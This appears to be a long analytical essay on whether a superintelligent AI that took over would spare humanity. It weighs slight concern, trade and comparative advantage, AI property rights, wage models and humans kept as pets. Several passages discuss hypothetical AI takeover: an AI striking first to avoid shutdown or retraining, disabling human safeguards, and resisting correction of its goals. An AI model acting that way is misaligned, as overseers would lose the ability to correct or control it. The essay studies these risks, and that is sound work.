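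Christiano thinks it is plausible that a superintelligence would care slightly about humans, because the one intelligent species we can observe cares about weaker creatures. He estimates that people would collectively spend much more than a millionth of their resources protecting the preferences of whatever weak creatures existed. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and he thinks most societies would spend far more than that on odd causes, such as helping aliens, treating fictional characters well or respecting gods that almost nobody believes in.

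Spending on conservation easily passes this test. The world spends an estimated $100 billion or more a year on protecting biodiversity, about a thousandth of its income. Much of this is self-interested, since people want clean water, fish and tourists. But if even a millionth of the money came from concern for other species for their own sake, that would be $100,000 a year, which is a billionth of the world's income and equivalent to a five-year delay for the AI.

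The comparison is less reassuring when we consider other spending. Government subsidies that damage nature are several times larger than conservation spending, and people spend vastly more on meat than on animal welfare. Conservation also tends to protect species rather than individuals, so a ranger may shoot a goat to save a rare plant. Human behavior shows that at least one kind of mind has slight concern for weaker creatures, but that this concern often gives way to stronger desires and may not protect any particular animal.

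One objection is that we may treat kindness as something minds naturally have only because humans happen to be kind. Aliens who happened to love some strange kind of art could make the same mistake and think that minds naturally love that art. Christiano replies that the aliens would still have to ask whether the AI they were building would kill them. We would be asking about kindness even if we weren't kind ourselves, so finding it in humans is evidence, though from only one case.

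Yudkowsky thinks human kindness depended on a long list of accidents. As Christiano summarises his view, our ancestors had to trade favours, usually lived near their allies, weren't clever enough to track relatives and debts exactly, and used empathy to predict what others would do. In his view, aliens might have a small chance of developing something similar, and machines almost none. Christiano argues that a long list of separate causes makes kindness seem less of a fluke, because other minds would have their own causes. AIs, for example, learn from text written by people who are often kind, and training rewards them for being kind to humans, or at least for appearing to be.

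Christiano finds one difference between evolution and machine learning compelling. Evolution shaped people's feelings while they were still fairly stupid, and it might have removed their kindness if it had kept shaping them once they were clever enough to do without it. Developers, by contrast, keep training AIs as the AIs become more capable. Christiano doubts this would remove kindness unless kindness made an AI do worse in training. He agrees, though, that training would eventually remove it if there were enough cases where being kind was a serious handicap.

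### Cheap things that nobody wants

Yudkowsky's reply about Bernard Arnault's $77 doesn't answer Christiano's argument. People do leave many cheap things undone because nobody wants them done, but Christiano assumes that the AI has a slight preference for keeping people alive.

A better version of the reply is that an AI could do endless things with a billionth of its resources, so anyone who expects it to save humans rather than build giant gold obelisks needs a reason. Christiano can answer that humans made the AI, filled its training data and were the most important other actors in its world, none of which is true of obelisks. The AI could also save humans and build obelisks, if it valued both slightly and each was worth the resources it required.

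Soares's more serious worry is that an AI may pass over even an outcome that takes very few resources if it likes a similar one better. He says he might pay $5 to give all the fish in the world what they want, but not if he could spend the same $5 on giving them what they want in a way that eventually taught them the meaning of friendship. An AI with slight concern for humans could likewise devote a billionth of its resources to something similar to humans instead of to humans.

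### Whether slight concern is easier to instil than full concern

Yudkowsky and Soares develop this worry in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page of the online supplement to their book. They argue that an AI's values don't lie on a single scale from bad to good. An AI that acts nicely 95% of the time need not be 95% nice inside, and an AI with some human-like values doesn't have all of our values at a low weight. For us to get anything we want from it, they say, it would have to care about us in precisely the right way, and giving it a little of that concern isn't much easier than giving it a lot.

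They imagine an AI that has every human value except the love of novelty. It would find the best possible day and repeat it forever. They don't expect this to happen, but they use it to illustrate how badly things could go if an AI with almost the right values controlled everything.

The example is a much stronger objection if the AI runs our lives than if it leaves us a small place to live. People on a protected Earth could find novelty for themselves, even if the AI didn't understand why they wanted it. The claim about slight concern requires only that the AI let people live. To do that, it needs some idea of what a living person is and some reluctance to kill one, which is far less than a complete theory of what makes human life good.

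It is still unclear whether anyone could instil even that much concern. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that people pick up preferences from almost anything. They predict that some reader will carry 41 stones into the house for a while because their book describes aliens who care about the number of stones in a nest. But they mostly expect this to be a human quirk, perhaps due to peer pressure and our tribal past. Even if a young AI picked up a little concern for free people getting what they want, they doubt that concern would survive once the AI began to examine and change itself.

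The reader who commented on Greenblatt's notes also argues that a great deal of alignment work would have to go right for an AI to care about actual people in a way that held up under a superintelligence's scrutiny. If the work had gone that well, he thinks, the AI probably wouldn't have taken over. A takeover would therefore be evidence that the AI lacks even slight concern of the right kind.

This reply does address the argument, because it gives a reason to think the weight would be zero. Christiano answers that an AI may have slight concern for humans without anyone aiming for it. Humans evolved without anyone trying to make them kind to other species, yet many of them are. So a failed attempt to give an AI human values wouldn't show that it had none of them. The takeover would still be some evidence against concern, but an AI can ​want power very much and also slightly want not to kill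 anyone, as many human conquerors did.

### Concern for something close to humans

In his exchange with Christiano, Soares said an AI was moderately likely to care a tiny bit about something like humans. But he expected it to act on that concern by building an improved imitation of us, which he doesn't count as letting us live.

*If Anyone Builds It* points out that even keen conservationists might like to remove mosquitoes that kill children, or parasites that eat animals alive. With enough power, they would probably keep an edited version of nature, because they also dislike suffering. An AI that wanted to preserve people would want other things too, and might edit us to suit them.

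The supplement also lists ways an AI could try to give people what they want and still get it wrong. It could grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It could hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or nudge them towards an odd ideal of its own. It might decide that nearly all animals count as people, and build a paradise for nematode worms. Or it could put digitised brains in a simulated world, where the first to master the controls would rule as dictator until the stars went out. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations rather than predictions.

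Most of the outcomes on the list are bad, but several of them leave people alive. The list is therefore very effective against the view that a kind superintelligence would give people happy lives, but much weaker against the narrower claim that humans would probably survive.

Christiano thinks it also misrepresents what helping someone is like. If the creatures you are trying to help hate what you are doing, you stop and try something else. Humans can talk, and nearly all of them would object to being replaced by copies. An AI wouldn't need a deep theory of human good to notice that objection. Soares replies that the danger may come in steps. People's preferences aren't very consistent, so they might agree to each change and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. He compares people to teenagers who have foolish philosophies and the power to commit to them permanently.

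Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the exchange took place, thinks an AI's idea of respecting other creatures' preferences would change as it thought harder about it. A person from an earlier age might be shocked to learn that we spend nothing on the gods who live in the sky. We spend nothing on them because we no longer believe they exist, not because we have become cruel. Habryka suspects that the idea of "what existing humans want" might look as confused to a superintelligence as sky gods do to us. Another participant replied that an AI with any kindness would foresee this and try to steer its thinking towards something still recognisably kind.

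Soares said the exchange made him think it somewhat more likely that an AI would keep existing people around and warp them rather than kill them. He considered adding a note allowing for stored or simulated minds to his predictions that "everyone dies." He still thought most forms of slight concern would end in death, though he wasn't sure his confidence was above 90%.

The strongest objection to the case for slight concern is that the AI may care about something to do with humans other than their actual wishes. The objection gets stronger as the concern gets weaker, because an AI willing to use very few resources on humans will look for the least demanding way to satisfy its concern. If it values the existence of human minds, uploads will do. If it values human happiness, it may prefer something simpler than a person that is easier to make happy. Christiano's point about consulting people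 is the right answer only for an AI that cares about what they actually want.

### Valuing welfare and respecting boundaries

An AI could care a great deal about welfare and still kill everyone. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in his essay *Being nicer than Clippy* that classical utilitarianism, the view that we should produce as much happiness as possible, is "omnicidal, too", at least in theory. Human bodies produce pleasure very inefficiently, so a strict utilitarian with enough power would rebuild them as hedonium, a hypothetical material that produces the most pleasure possible from each unit of matter and energy. Yudkowsky's sentence about atoms applies to this AI as much as to a paperclip maximizer.

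Carlsmith thinks decent people don't act like this because they have a kind of niceness that gives other people's preferences some weight of their own. He discusses a thought experiment that Yudkowsky put to the podcaster Lex Fridman, in which Fridman is trapped in a computer run by slow-moving aliens whose values he dislikes. Yudkowsky accepted that Fridman wouldn't slaughter them all to escape, even if he could. The aliens don't want to die, and for a nice person that is in itself a reason not to kill them, whatever he could build with their atoms.

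In Carlsmith's account, much of this niceness is about respecting boundaries. He imagines a group of law-abiding people who spend all their spare money on paperclips and fill their garages with them. Their neighbours may think this is a terrible waste, but they don't break in and put the garages to better use. A utilitarian ranks whole worlds and so has a view on how every garage should be used, whereas someone who respects boundaries can let other people waste their own property.

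This separates the fear that AI will kill us and take what we have from the fear, often held alongside it, that AI will fill distant galaxies with things we consider worthless. If the paperclip-lovers became the most powerful group on Earth by honest means and kept respecting everyone else's rights, they might still turn nearly all the galaxies into paperclips. Carlsmith would regard that as a catastrophic waste, but he thinks it is a very different wrong from murder, because the galaxies were never ours.

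An AI that respected boundaries would avoid most of the distortions that Soares fears. It wouldn't need to know what was good for people, because it wouldn't be trying to improve them. Another participant in the exchange with Christiano likewise said that if he met aliens and was afraid of getting their preferences wrong, he could leave them alone. Carlsmith doesn't argue that AIs will turn out this way. He is interested in what human niceness consists of, and says he isn't claiming that many other kinds of mind would arrive at the same ethics.

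Respecting boundaries would also take more of an AI's resources than some other kinds of concern. The AI couldn't move people into shelters or scan their brains without their agreement, so it would have to preserve the Earth, which takes the most resources of Greenblatt's options. On his figures, a billionth of the AI's resources would be enough, but a trillionth would be enough only if the delay were less than two days.

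The AI would also need a view about what belongs to us. Carlsmith admits that this is difficult even among humans, and asks whether wild animals have a right to their territory. Sunlight would be an even harder case. People have always depended on it, but nobody owns the Sun, and an AI that built solar collectors in empty space would not have entered anyone's home. It could leave every person's body and property alone and still kill the crops by blocking their sunlight.

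## The case that humans would be worth keeping for trade or use

An AI that gave no weight to people's rights or welfare could still have a selfish reason to keep them alive. In the earlier example of the workshop and the garden, the agent would have spared the garden if someone had given it more than the 15 paperclips it gained by stripping the garden. People might be able to make a similar trade by offering the AI their work. The economic principle of comparative advantage suggests that the AI could gain from their work even if it were better than them at every job. It is much less clear that this gain would exceed the value of the land, energy and food that people use.

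### How the stronger side gains from trade

Comparative advantage is David Ricardo's result that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky thinks people rely on it far too much. In his essay arguing that a superintelligence wouldn't spare us any sunlight, he explains it with two imaginary countries. Freedonia needs 6 hours of labour to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours for each of those batches. Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

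| | Freedonia's labour | Sylvania's labour |
|---|---|---|
| No trade | 26 hours | 50 hours |
| Freedonia swaps 30 buns for 15 hot dogs | 25 hours | 45 hours |

Freedonia spends 8 hours making the extra buns and receives hot dogs that would have taken it 9 hours. Sylvania spends 15 hours on the hot dogs and receives buns that would have taken it 20. Both save time, although Freedonia is faster at making both foods.

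Both countries gain from this trade because Freedonia gives up making 2.25 buns for each hot dog it makes, while Sylvania gives up only 1.5. Any price between those figures leaves both better off, and here they trade at 2 buns per hot dog. If Freedonia became ten times as fast at both jobs, it would still give up 2.25 buns per hot dog, so some price would still suit both. This is why some people hope humans could keep trading with an AI however capable it became.

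### The cost of keeping the weaker side alive

The example assumes that the Sylvanians will survive whatever Freedonia does. Yudkowsky objects that real workers need food and a place to live, which a stronger party may prefer to take for itself.

Now suppose Freedonia could seize Sylvania's land, and that the Sylvanians can work at most 60 hours and would starve without their 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia's best choice depends on how many hours of labour the land would save it each time, minus the hours the conquest would take.

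| Hours the land would save Freedonia | What the Sylvanians must do to be worth more alive |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 | Trade at the present price |
| 1 to 4 | Accept a worse price, down to 1.5 buns per hot dog |
| 4 to 10 | Work longer than they would have without any trade |
| More than 10 | Nothing they can offer is enough |

At 1.5 buns per hot dog, Freedonia would get 20 hot dogs for its 30 buns and work 22 hours instead of 26. If the Sylvanians worked all 60 hours, they could make 60 hot dogs and trade half of them for the buns they needed. Freedonia would then work only 16 hours, and the Sylvanians would have no more labor to offer.

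The Sylvanians' position gets worse as Freedonia becomes more capable. Suppose their land could power machines that do half an hour of Freedonian work. At first Freedonia should leave the land alone, because trade saves it an hour. Once Freedonia is ten times as fast at everything, the same trade saves it only six minutes, because it could have made the hot dogs itself in a tenth of the time, while the land still provides half an hour of work. Once Freedonia is a hundred times as fast, even the Sylvanians' full 60 hours of work would save it only six minutes, so it would do better to take the land whatever they offered.

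Comparative advantage can therefore last forever while the gain from it becomes too small to keep anyone alive. Yudkowsky applies this to the sunlight that falls on Earth, which is about as small a share of the Sun's output as $77 is of Bernard Arnault's fortune. He says it would be rather odd if people could use that sunlight to produce more of what a superintelligence wanted than the superintelligence could. Even if the AI wanted what we were selling, it would have no reason to give up the sunlight for it if it could get the same thing using less. Arnault might value a cookie at $77, but he won't pay you $77 for it if a shop sells the same cookie for a dollar.

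Yudkowsky also mentions the European settlement of the Americas. Europeans traded with Native Americans on a large scale for generations, particularly for furs. Fur traders needed people who lived on the land and knew how to trap there, but farmers wanted the land itself and eventually got it in most places.

### What happened to the horses

Horses are the usual example of workers whose labor became worth less than their upkeep. American farms had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 but only about 3 million in 1960, because cars, lorries and tractors had taken over their work. Horses could still pull carts as well as before, and farmers would presumably have used them at some price, but that price no longer covered the cost of feeding them. In 1915, growing feed for horses and mules took up roughly a quarter of the country's cropland, and farmers who bought tractors could use that land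 to grow something they could sell.

Before the car, better machines had meant more work for horses. Horse numbers rose through most of the railway age because trains brought more goods to stations, and horses had to haul them the rest of the way. Someone extrapolating from the nineteenth century would have expected this to continue. People who expect automation to keep creating jobs for humans because every earlier wave did may be making the same mistake.

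Unlike people, though, horses couldn't own land, learn another trade, or organise against being replaced by tractors. Their numbers also fell mostly because farmers stopped breeding them, although many were slaughtered. An AI with no use for human workers might similarly let the population dwindle, but it would have to feed people in the meantime. The United States now has more than six million horses again, mainly because people like them, which is a reason to keep them that doesn't depend on their work.

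### Whether we would trade with ants

People often dismiss the idea of trading with a superintelligence by saying that we don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, argues that ants could do a lot of useful work for us, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, guarding crops against other insects, or finding leaks inside walls. We can't get most of this by force, since killing ants gives us only their dirt and a few crumbs. Grace therefore thinks people are wrong to explain the lack of trade by assuming that ants have nothing we want, or that we could simply take it if they did.

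Grace estimates that ants could sweep a small cafeteria for about $5 a day, while a human cleaner costs around $35 an hour. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants would need 2 kg of food a day, which would cost about $3 if they were paid in sugar. She raises this to $5 to make the work more attractive than foraging. Meat ants can strip a small carcass at around 70 grams a day, which is more than she guesses people drop on the cafeteria floor.

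Grace concludes that the main obstacle to trading with ants is communication. We can't tell them what we want or promise them anything in return. Both sides would benefit if we could just offer to spare them in exchange for leaving the house. An AI will be able to talk to us, so she thinks the comparison of humans to ants fails in the most important respect.

Grace is right that the comparison is a bad one, but being able to communicate doesn't guarantee trade. We can tell a sheepdog what to do and reward it for doing it, but we don't negotiate with it. We own it, decide whether it breeds, and give it whatever keeps it working. Slaveholders could also talk to the people they enslaved. A party with enough power can use communication to give orders, so Grace's argument gives us more reason to expect the AI to use us than to expect it to pay us fairly.

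A robot vacuum would also be cheaper for the cafeteria than either ants or a cleaner. A $300 model that lasts three years costs less than 30 cents a day, plus a little electricity. We would hire ants only for jobs that no machine could do for less, and there would be fewer of those each year. Grace accepts that something like this may happen to us. She writes that we will eventually be less useful to AIs than ants could be to us, though not necessarily as soon as AIs become powerful.

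Soares has a more drastic version of the same reply. He argues that even if an AI gained by trading with us, a capable enough one could gain more by rearranging our atoms into a better trading partner. Our atoms aren't essential to this argument, just as they added little to the earlier case for killing us, because an AI could build the better partner from other materials and run it on the energy we had been using. The reply does require that, for every kind of work the AI still wants from people, it can build a replacement that uses fewer resources. That seems safe to assume of a mature superintelligence, but risky to assume of an AI that has only just overtaken us.

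### Giving AIs the right to own property and make contracts

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that the law should make trade with AIs possible before they become that powerful. Companies now own their AIs and can shut down or retrain any that turn out to have the wrong goals. A capable AI with such goals would expect this and have a reason to strike first, which would give people an even stronger reason to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein use invented payoffs to illustrate this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer peace.

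| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Some obvious ways to prevent conflict between people and an AI fail. Threatening to punish the AI won't deter it if it already expects people to switch it off. Giving it a right not to be switched off won't reassure it, because people could withdraw the right later. A contract not to attack wouldn't work either, because the losing side would no longer exist to enforce it.

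Salib and Goldstein therefore propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who damage them, as companies already can. Humans and AIs could then make many small deals, each enforceable in court, such as trading computing power for a cancer cure. In the model, every deal is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 deals each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by a surprise attack.

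This depends on how patient the two sides are. Salib and Goldstein don't discount later gains, and say that discounting would generally just mean more deals were needed. That is true only if the discount is very small. If each deal is worth a fraction d less than the one before, an endless series of them is worth 3/d, which is more than 5,000 only if d is below 0.06%. At 1% per deal, the series is worth only 300. With one deal a day, the limit is about 20% a year, and a fairly patient AI would discount by less than that. With one deal a year, the limit is 0.06% a year, and hardly anyone is that patient.

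It also matters whether either side can predict when trade will end, because an AI could trade now and attack later. In Salib and Goldstein's model, cooperation lasts only if the number of deals has no fixed limit. If an AI could predict when human work would stop being useful to it, attacking would become the better choice once fewer than 1,667 deals remained. People who could predict this too would have a reason to attack before then.

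Even without a known end, mutual attack remains a stable outcome, because neither side wants to trust the other and then be attacked. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant the rights early, while AIs are still weak and doing so would show that people meant it. They cite evidence from human conflicts that trade promotes peace. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other have less religious violence today, and Israelis given Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade in an experiment became more likely to vote for peace. But in both cases the two groups were far more alike in ability than people and a superintelligence would be.

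### When the proposal stops working

Salib and Goldstein divide AIs into three levels of power. People can control a low-power AI without giving it rights. A moderate-power AI is a serious threat, but it could lose a war or suffer heavy losses in winning one, and it still has something to gain from human work. Rights make a difference only at this level. A high-power AI can defeat people with almost no loss to itself and has no use for their labour. If this is the first kind of AI that people consider giving rights to, Salib and Goldstein say that people will die whether or not they grant those rights.

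One of their examples helps to explain why the threat of war protects people less as an AI gets stronger. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. War is then worth 40% of the resources to each side, so each should prefer any peaceful division that gives it more than 40%. More generally, if the AI wins with probability p and the war destroys a share D, the most that people can keep through bargaining is:

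1 − p(1 − D)

If the AI has a 99% chance of winning and war would destroy 20% of the resources at stake, people can keep up to about 21% of them. If the AI is certain to win, people can keep only the share they could destroy. Salib and Goldstein suggest increasing that share with a system that would wreck the production of advanced chips if an AI took over. This could work for a while, but it would give the AI a strong reason to disable the system, and perhaps disarm its owners, as soon as it safely could.

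A superintelligence that nobody can stop has little to fear from a war, so people would have to rely on the value of their work. Salib and Goldstein think that work could stay valuable for a very long time. They imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers and which is short of computer chips. Any chips it used to control repair robots couldn't be used to find primes, so it might hire people to maintain its servers in exchange for vaccine formulas. People don't need advanced chips to live, so employing them wouldn't use up any.

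Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their argument would fail if the AI were short of energy rather than chips, because it would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people "starve in the dark." They hope that a very powerful AI would solve this problem with fusion, leaving it short of chips again. But running enough fusion plants on Earth would make the planet too hot for people. The AI would have to limit its industry to keep its workers alive, and their work would have to be worth more than the output it gave up.

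Salib and Goldstein also think that trade with people would generally become more valuable as the AI grew more powerful, because its time would be worth more. The hot dog example suggests that this is true only if the AI improves faster at finding primes than at looking after servers. If it gets ten times better at both, handing the servers over to people saves it a tenth as much time as before, and each hour saved yields ten times as many primes. The trade is then worth the same number of primes as before, but the energy that people use could produce ten times as many.

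The rights could help a moderate-power AI become a high-power one, since it could spend its earnings on computing power, weapons or influence. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight, and would not give them a right to privacy or to copy themselves. They argue that without rights the conflict would happen anyway, so at worst the rights would delay it. A delay could still be very harmful if people might have won the earlier conflict but would certainly lose the later one.

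### What human work would earn

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Yale economist Pascual Restrepo works out what people would earn if machines could do every job. He assumes that enough computing power can replace any kind of human work, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor*, suggest that we might read his paper as a formal version of the argument that AIs would find it useful to deal with us even if we were like ants to them.

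In Restrepo's model, people go on earning wages because their work saves compute that the economy can use elsewhere. For work that machines also do, the long-run wage is:

wage = A × C

Here C is the compute a machine would need to do the worker's job, and A is what one unit of compute produces. If replacing an accountant took 3 units and each unit produced $50 a day, she would earn $150 a day. An employer who had to pay her more would use the machine.

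Machines would eventually do every kind of work essential for growth, such as producing energy or advancing science, though people might still do some of it alongside them. Other work, perhaps including hospitality or live performance, might stay entirely in human hands. That work would pay even less than the formula allows, because otherwise it would be worth automating too.

Wages would stop rising while the economy kept growing, so labour's share of income would fall towards zero. Restrepo uses estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second and that the economy might one day perform 10⁵⁴. Eight billion brains would then account for at most about one part in 10²⁶ of the economy's computation. He observes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but that nobody would notice if this happened in that future economy.

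His account of why Ricardo's logic breaks down is especially relevant to the AI's motives. When one trading partner is much larger than the other, it has to make both goods for itself, because the smaller partner can't supply enough. The two therefore don't each specialise in what they do relatively best, although people often imagine that humans and AIs would. Prices settle at the larger partner's own costs. In the hot dog example, the price is 2.25 buns per hot dog, so Freedonia gains nothing and Sylvania gets the whole benefit. This is good for human wages, but it gives the AI no reason to keep the humans. An AI that wanted a share of the benefit would have to pay people less than a competitive market would.

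Restrepo is still fairly optimistic about people's living standards. He argues that people as a group couldn't earn less than they do now, because some of them could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before. If they would earn more there, the economy wasn't using their labour efficiently. He admits that the argument fails if land, energy or anything else besides compute and labour is scarce, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for it, but he expects AI to make such things more plentiful. He adds that people own the land, so they would collect the rent even if their wages fell.

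The model also suggests that if energy were the only scarce resource, a wage would buy the amount of energy a machine would need to do the same work. People could then support themselves only if a machine would use more energy doing their jobs than they needed to stay alive.

With present technology, whether people would be worth keeping for their work depends on how much computation that work takes. A leading AI chip of 2023 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and uses 700 watts. By Restrepo's range of estimates for the brain's computation, machines that matched one person for eight hours a day would use between about 2,300 and 230,000 watts on average. A person's body uses 100 watts, but the world has about 2,000 square metres of cropland for each person, and solar panels on that land would produce roughly 74,000 watts. People might therefore be worth keeping at first if the higher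 estimate were right. That would change as chips became more efficient, much as farmers stopped needing horses when tractors improved.

Owning land would protect people from this only if the AI respected their ownership. A landlord can live comfortably without working because courts make tenants pay rent, but nothing would force an AI that had taken over to pay. Unless it had another reason to respect people's property, they would have only their labour to offer.

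### Being interesting

Some people hope that an AI would keep us for something other than ordinary work, and Yudkowsky and Soares report two such views in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, a page of their book's supplement. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of AI research, thought that an AI with a taste for making things simple would come to love humans because we are so good at simplifying. xAI, founded by Elon Musk, has said it will make its AI care about truth and curiosity, and expects this to protect people because they produce truths and are interesting to study.

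Yudkowsky and Soares test the idea by replacing truth with symmetry, which sounds less noble. Humans are fairly symmetrical and make a lot of wheels, but an AI that valued symmetry could rearrange our atoms into something more symmetrical, or build factories that made wheels faster. Even if only humans could satisfy its odd idea of symmetry, it would do better to clone the most symmetrical person alive and store the copies using few resources. They say the same holds for truth and beauty, because the people now living would be nowhere near the best way to score highly on whatever measure the AI used.

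Farm animals show what can happen when a species is the best available source of something. We have no better way to get eggs than from hens, so there are billions of hens. Many live in cages, and farmers have bred them to lay far more eggs than their ancestors did. Their survival depends on our not finding a substitute for them, and companies are already trying to find one for beef. An AI that needed human conversation or art might likewise keep people in whatever conditions produced the most of it for the least energy.

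A subtler hope is that human advice would stay valuable because our minds work differently from an AI's. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence could design many kinds of AI mind, which would be more varied than humans and use less energy. They note that a human and an AI playing chess together now do worse than the AI alone, and that doctors who use an AI to make diagnoses often do worse than the AI alone. Both tasks have clear right answers, so they are weaker evidence about art or about questions with no agreed standard for a good answer.

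Curiosity about humans is harder to satisfy with a substitute. We are the only technological civilisation that an AI could study at close range, and something built to resemble us wouldn't be the same evidence, just as a palaeontologist learns nothing new from a perfect copy of a fossil. An AI that wanted to understand how such civilisations arise would therefore have a reason not to destroy us. But it might need only a few thousand people and very good records of the rest, and nobody would agree to some of the most informative experiments.

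## Humans kept as pets: how it could happen and whether it would be bad

An AI that kept people only to study them would have no reason to go on feeding them once it had learned enough. A pet is more secure because its owner wants the animal itself. People feed dogs that do no work and pay vets to keep old cats alive. An AI would therefore have to care at least a little about having humans around to keep them as pets. In the earlier formula, an AI with a w of zero would give up nothing to do so.

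Soares agrees that an AI that enjoyed our company wouldn't kill us. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he compares us to the horses that people still keep because they like them, but adds that an AI would have to like having us around more than anything it could build by taking us apart. The people alive today would survive as pets only if the AI were attached to them in particular. If it just liked human company, it could breed or build people it liked more, as someone who likes dogs in general might replace an old one with a puppy.

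Enjoying someone's company is also different from caring about what they want. Most people wish wild rabbits well without wanting one in the house, and some devoted cat owners have their cats declawed to protect the sofa. An AI with the slight concern that Christiano describes might leave people alone, while one that was much fonder of them might keep them somewhere they hated.

### From Musk's Labrador to Hinton's mothers

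Elon Musk revived the pet image in 2015 and, like Minsky in 1970, treated becoming pets as the lucky outcome. He told the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson that a superintelligence able to keep reprogramming itself would be the end of the story for humans, and that we would be like a pet Labrador "if we're lucky". The remark is in the transcript of StarTalk's *The Future of Humanity with Elon Musk*, an episode that StarTalk's *Sunday* (2015) announced for 22 March. TweakTown's *Elon Musk on AI* quotes Musk as saying that we "won't" be like a Labrador, which makes the remark nonsensical, but Motherboard's version matches the transcript.

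Musk meant this as a warning. When Tyson suggested that the machines would keep the docile humans and get rid of the violent ones, Musk replied that the outcome depended on what the AI was trying to maximise. If it were human happiness, the AI might kill everyone who was unhappy and inject the rest with dopamine and serotonin. The AI in his example treats humans terribly because it is trying to maximise their happiness, not because it is indifferent to them.

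Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak went from fearing this future to welcoming it within about three months. In March 2015 he told the Australian Financial Review that the future was "scary and very bad for people", as Quartz reported, and wondered whether we would be gods, family pets or ants. Thinking about life as a pet made him decide to treat his own dog very well, and by June he was feeding it fillet steak and chicken every night, according to ITPro's *Steve Wozniak says humans will become robot pets*. That month he told a technology conference in Austin that robots would treat us much like dogs in a few hundred years, and that this would be good for us, according to Snyder (2015), in *Apple's co-founder*.

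Wozniak's reasons for changing his mind are weak. He said such clever machines would know they had to preserve nature, which includes humans. People need nature for food and air, but a machine that runs on sunlight doesn't, and it might prefer an atmosphere without oxygen because oxygen rusts metal. He also expected the machines to realise they needed us, which may be true early on, but they would need us less as they improved. His last reason, that we were the "gods originally", would help only if AIs felt some loyalty to their makers.

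Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks, doesn't expect such feelings to appear by themselves and wants developers to build them in. In a speech in Las Vegas on 12 August 2025, he called for "AI mothers rather than AI assistants", according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *'They're going to be much smarter than us'*. According to Egan's CNN report, *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive*, Hinton thinks technology companies are wrong to hope they can keep AIs submissive, because the AIs will be much smarter than we are and will soon want to stay alive and gain more control. The only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother, so he wants AIs to have something like maternal instincts, though he said he didn't know how anyone could do this technically.

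Hinton has kept to the proposal since. In August 2026 he said that we must make AIs care about us more than they care about themselves, and that we might manage it because we are still in control (Egan, *Godfather of AI*, 2026). That October he told The Telegraph that humanity would otherwise be "toast" (IBTimes UK, *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'*, 2026).

### Whether an AI could love us like a mother

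A baby controls its mother only because she already cares about it. Its crying wouldn't work on someone who didn't mind the noise or could leave the room. Hinton's comparison therefore shows that a powerful being with the right motives can serve a weak one, which few people in this dispute deny, but not that the weak one could control a powerful being that lacked those motives.

Hinton expects that most superintelligent AIs would not edit away their maternal instinct, because a mother who doesn't want her child to die won't want to become someone who would let it die. This is a good argument, and it follows Bostrom's point that agents have reason to keep their present terminal goals. But an AI with a slightly wrong version of the instinct would have the same reason to keep it, and would resist our attempts to correct it.

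Several people object to using motherhood as the model. Harrison Dupré, in *The "Godfather of AI" Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, doubts that the maternal instinct exists, since many mothers bond with a new baby only over time. This counts against Hinton's choice of words more than his plan. If caring for a child is partly learned, it might be easier to give to a machine that learns than a fixed instinct would be. Fei-Fei Li, another leading AI researcher, told CNN that nobody should have to give up their dignity to a tool. Emmett Shear, who runs the AI company Softmax, would rather build collaborative relationships between humans and AIs, though these may not last if humans have little to contribute.

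A bigger difference between Hinton's AI mothers and real ones is that the AI's children would never grow up to run their own lives. A human mother normally expects her baby to do so, and much of what she does is meant to bring that about. People could never catch up with the AI, so they would stay dependent for their whole lives, in much the same position as a well-loved dog. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* reports that Hinton wrote on a slide at a conference in Toronto that AI mothers would want people to realise their "full but rather limited potential".

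Other people hope an AI will look after us because we are its parents. In *Will AI treat us as its "parents"?*, another page of their book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that almost all mammals and birds care for their young, but the young grow up to care for their parents in only a few species. They think humans do so because our ancestors had long childhoods, lived in groups and benefited from grandparents who could mind children and pass on knowledge, so families that looked after their old people left more descendants. None of this is likely to be true of an AI.

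This makes filial duty look unreliable, but it is less of a problem for Hinton, because parental care has evolved many times. But that care evolved in animals that shared genes with their young, and an AI has no such connection to us.

Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI that acquired something like filial duty would probably still be bad for us. Evolution selected people for having descendants, but people care instead about things that used to go with having descendants, such as sex. Training an AI to love its parents could likewise make it care about things that went with such love during training. It might understand exactly what we meant by filial duty and still care about its own version. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest such an AI could freeze us as if in amber, keep us alive against our will, or stop us from having children and make the last generation modestly comfortable.

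The argument is persuasive about the risk but less so about how bad the results would be. Parents love their children without caring how many of their genes reach the next generation, and the children benefit. Affection that imperfectly copies what the trainer wanted can still be good for whoever receives it. The last example, a comfortable life without children, is how many owners treat their dogs. It is also much milder than the other two examples, and most people now alive would surely prefer it to death.

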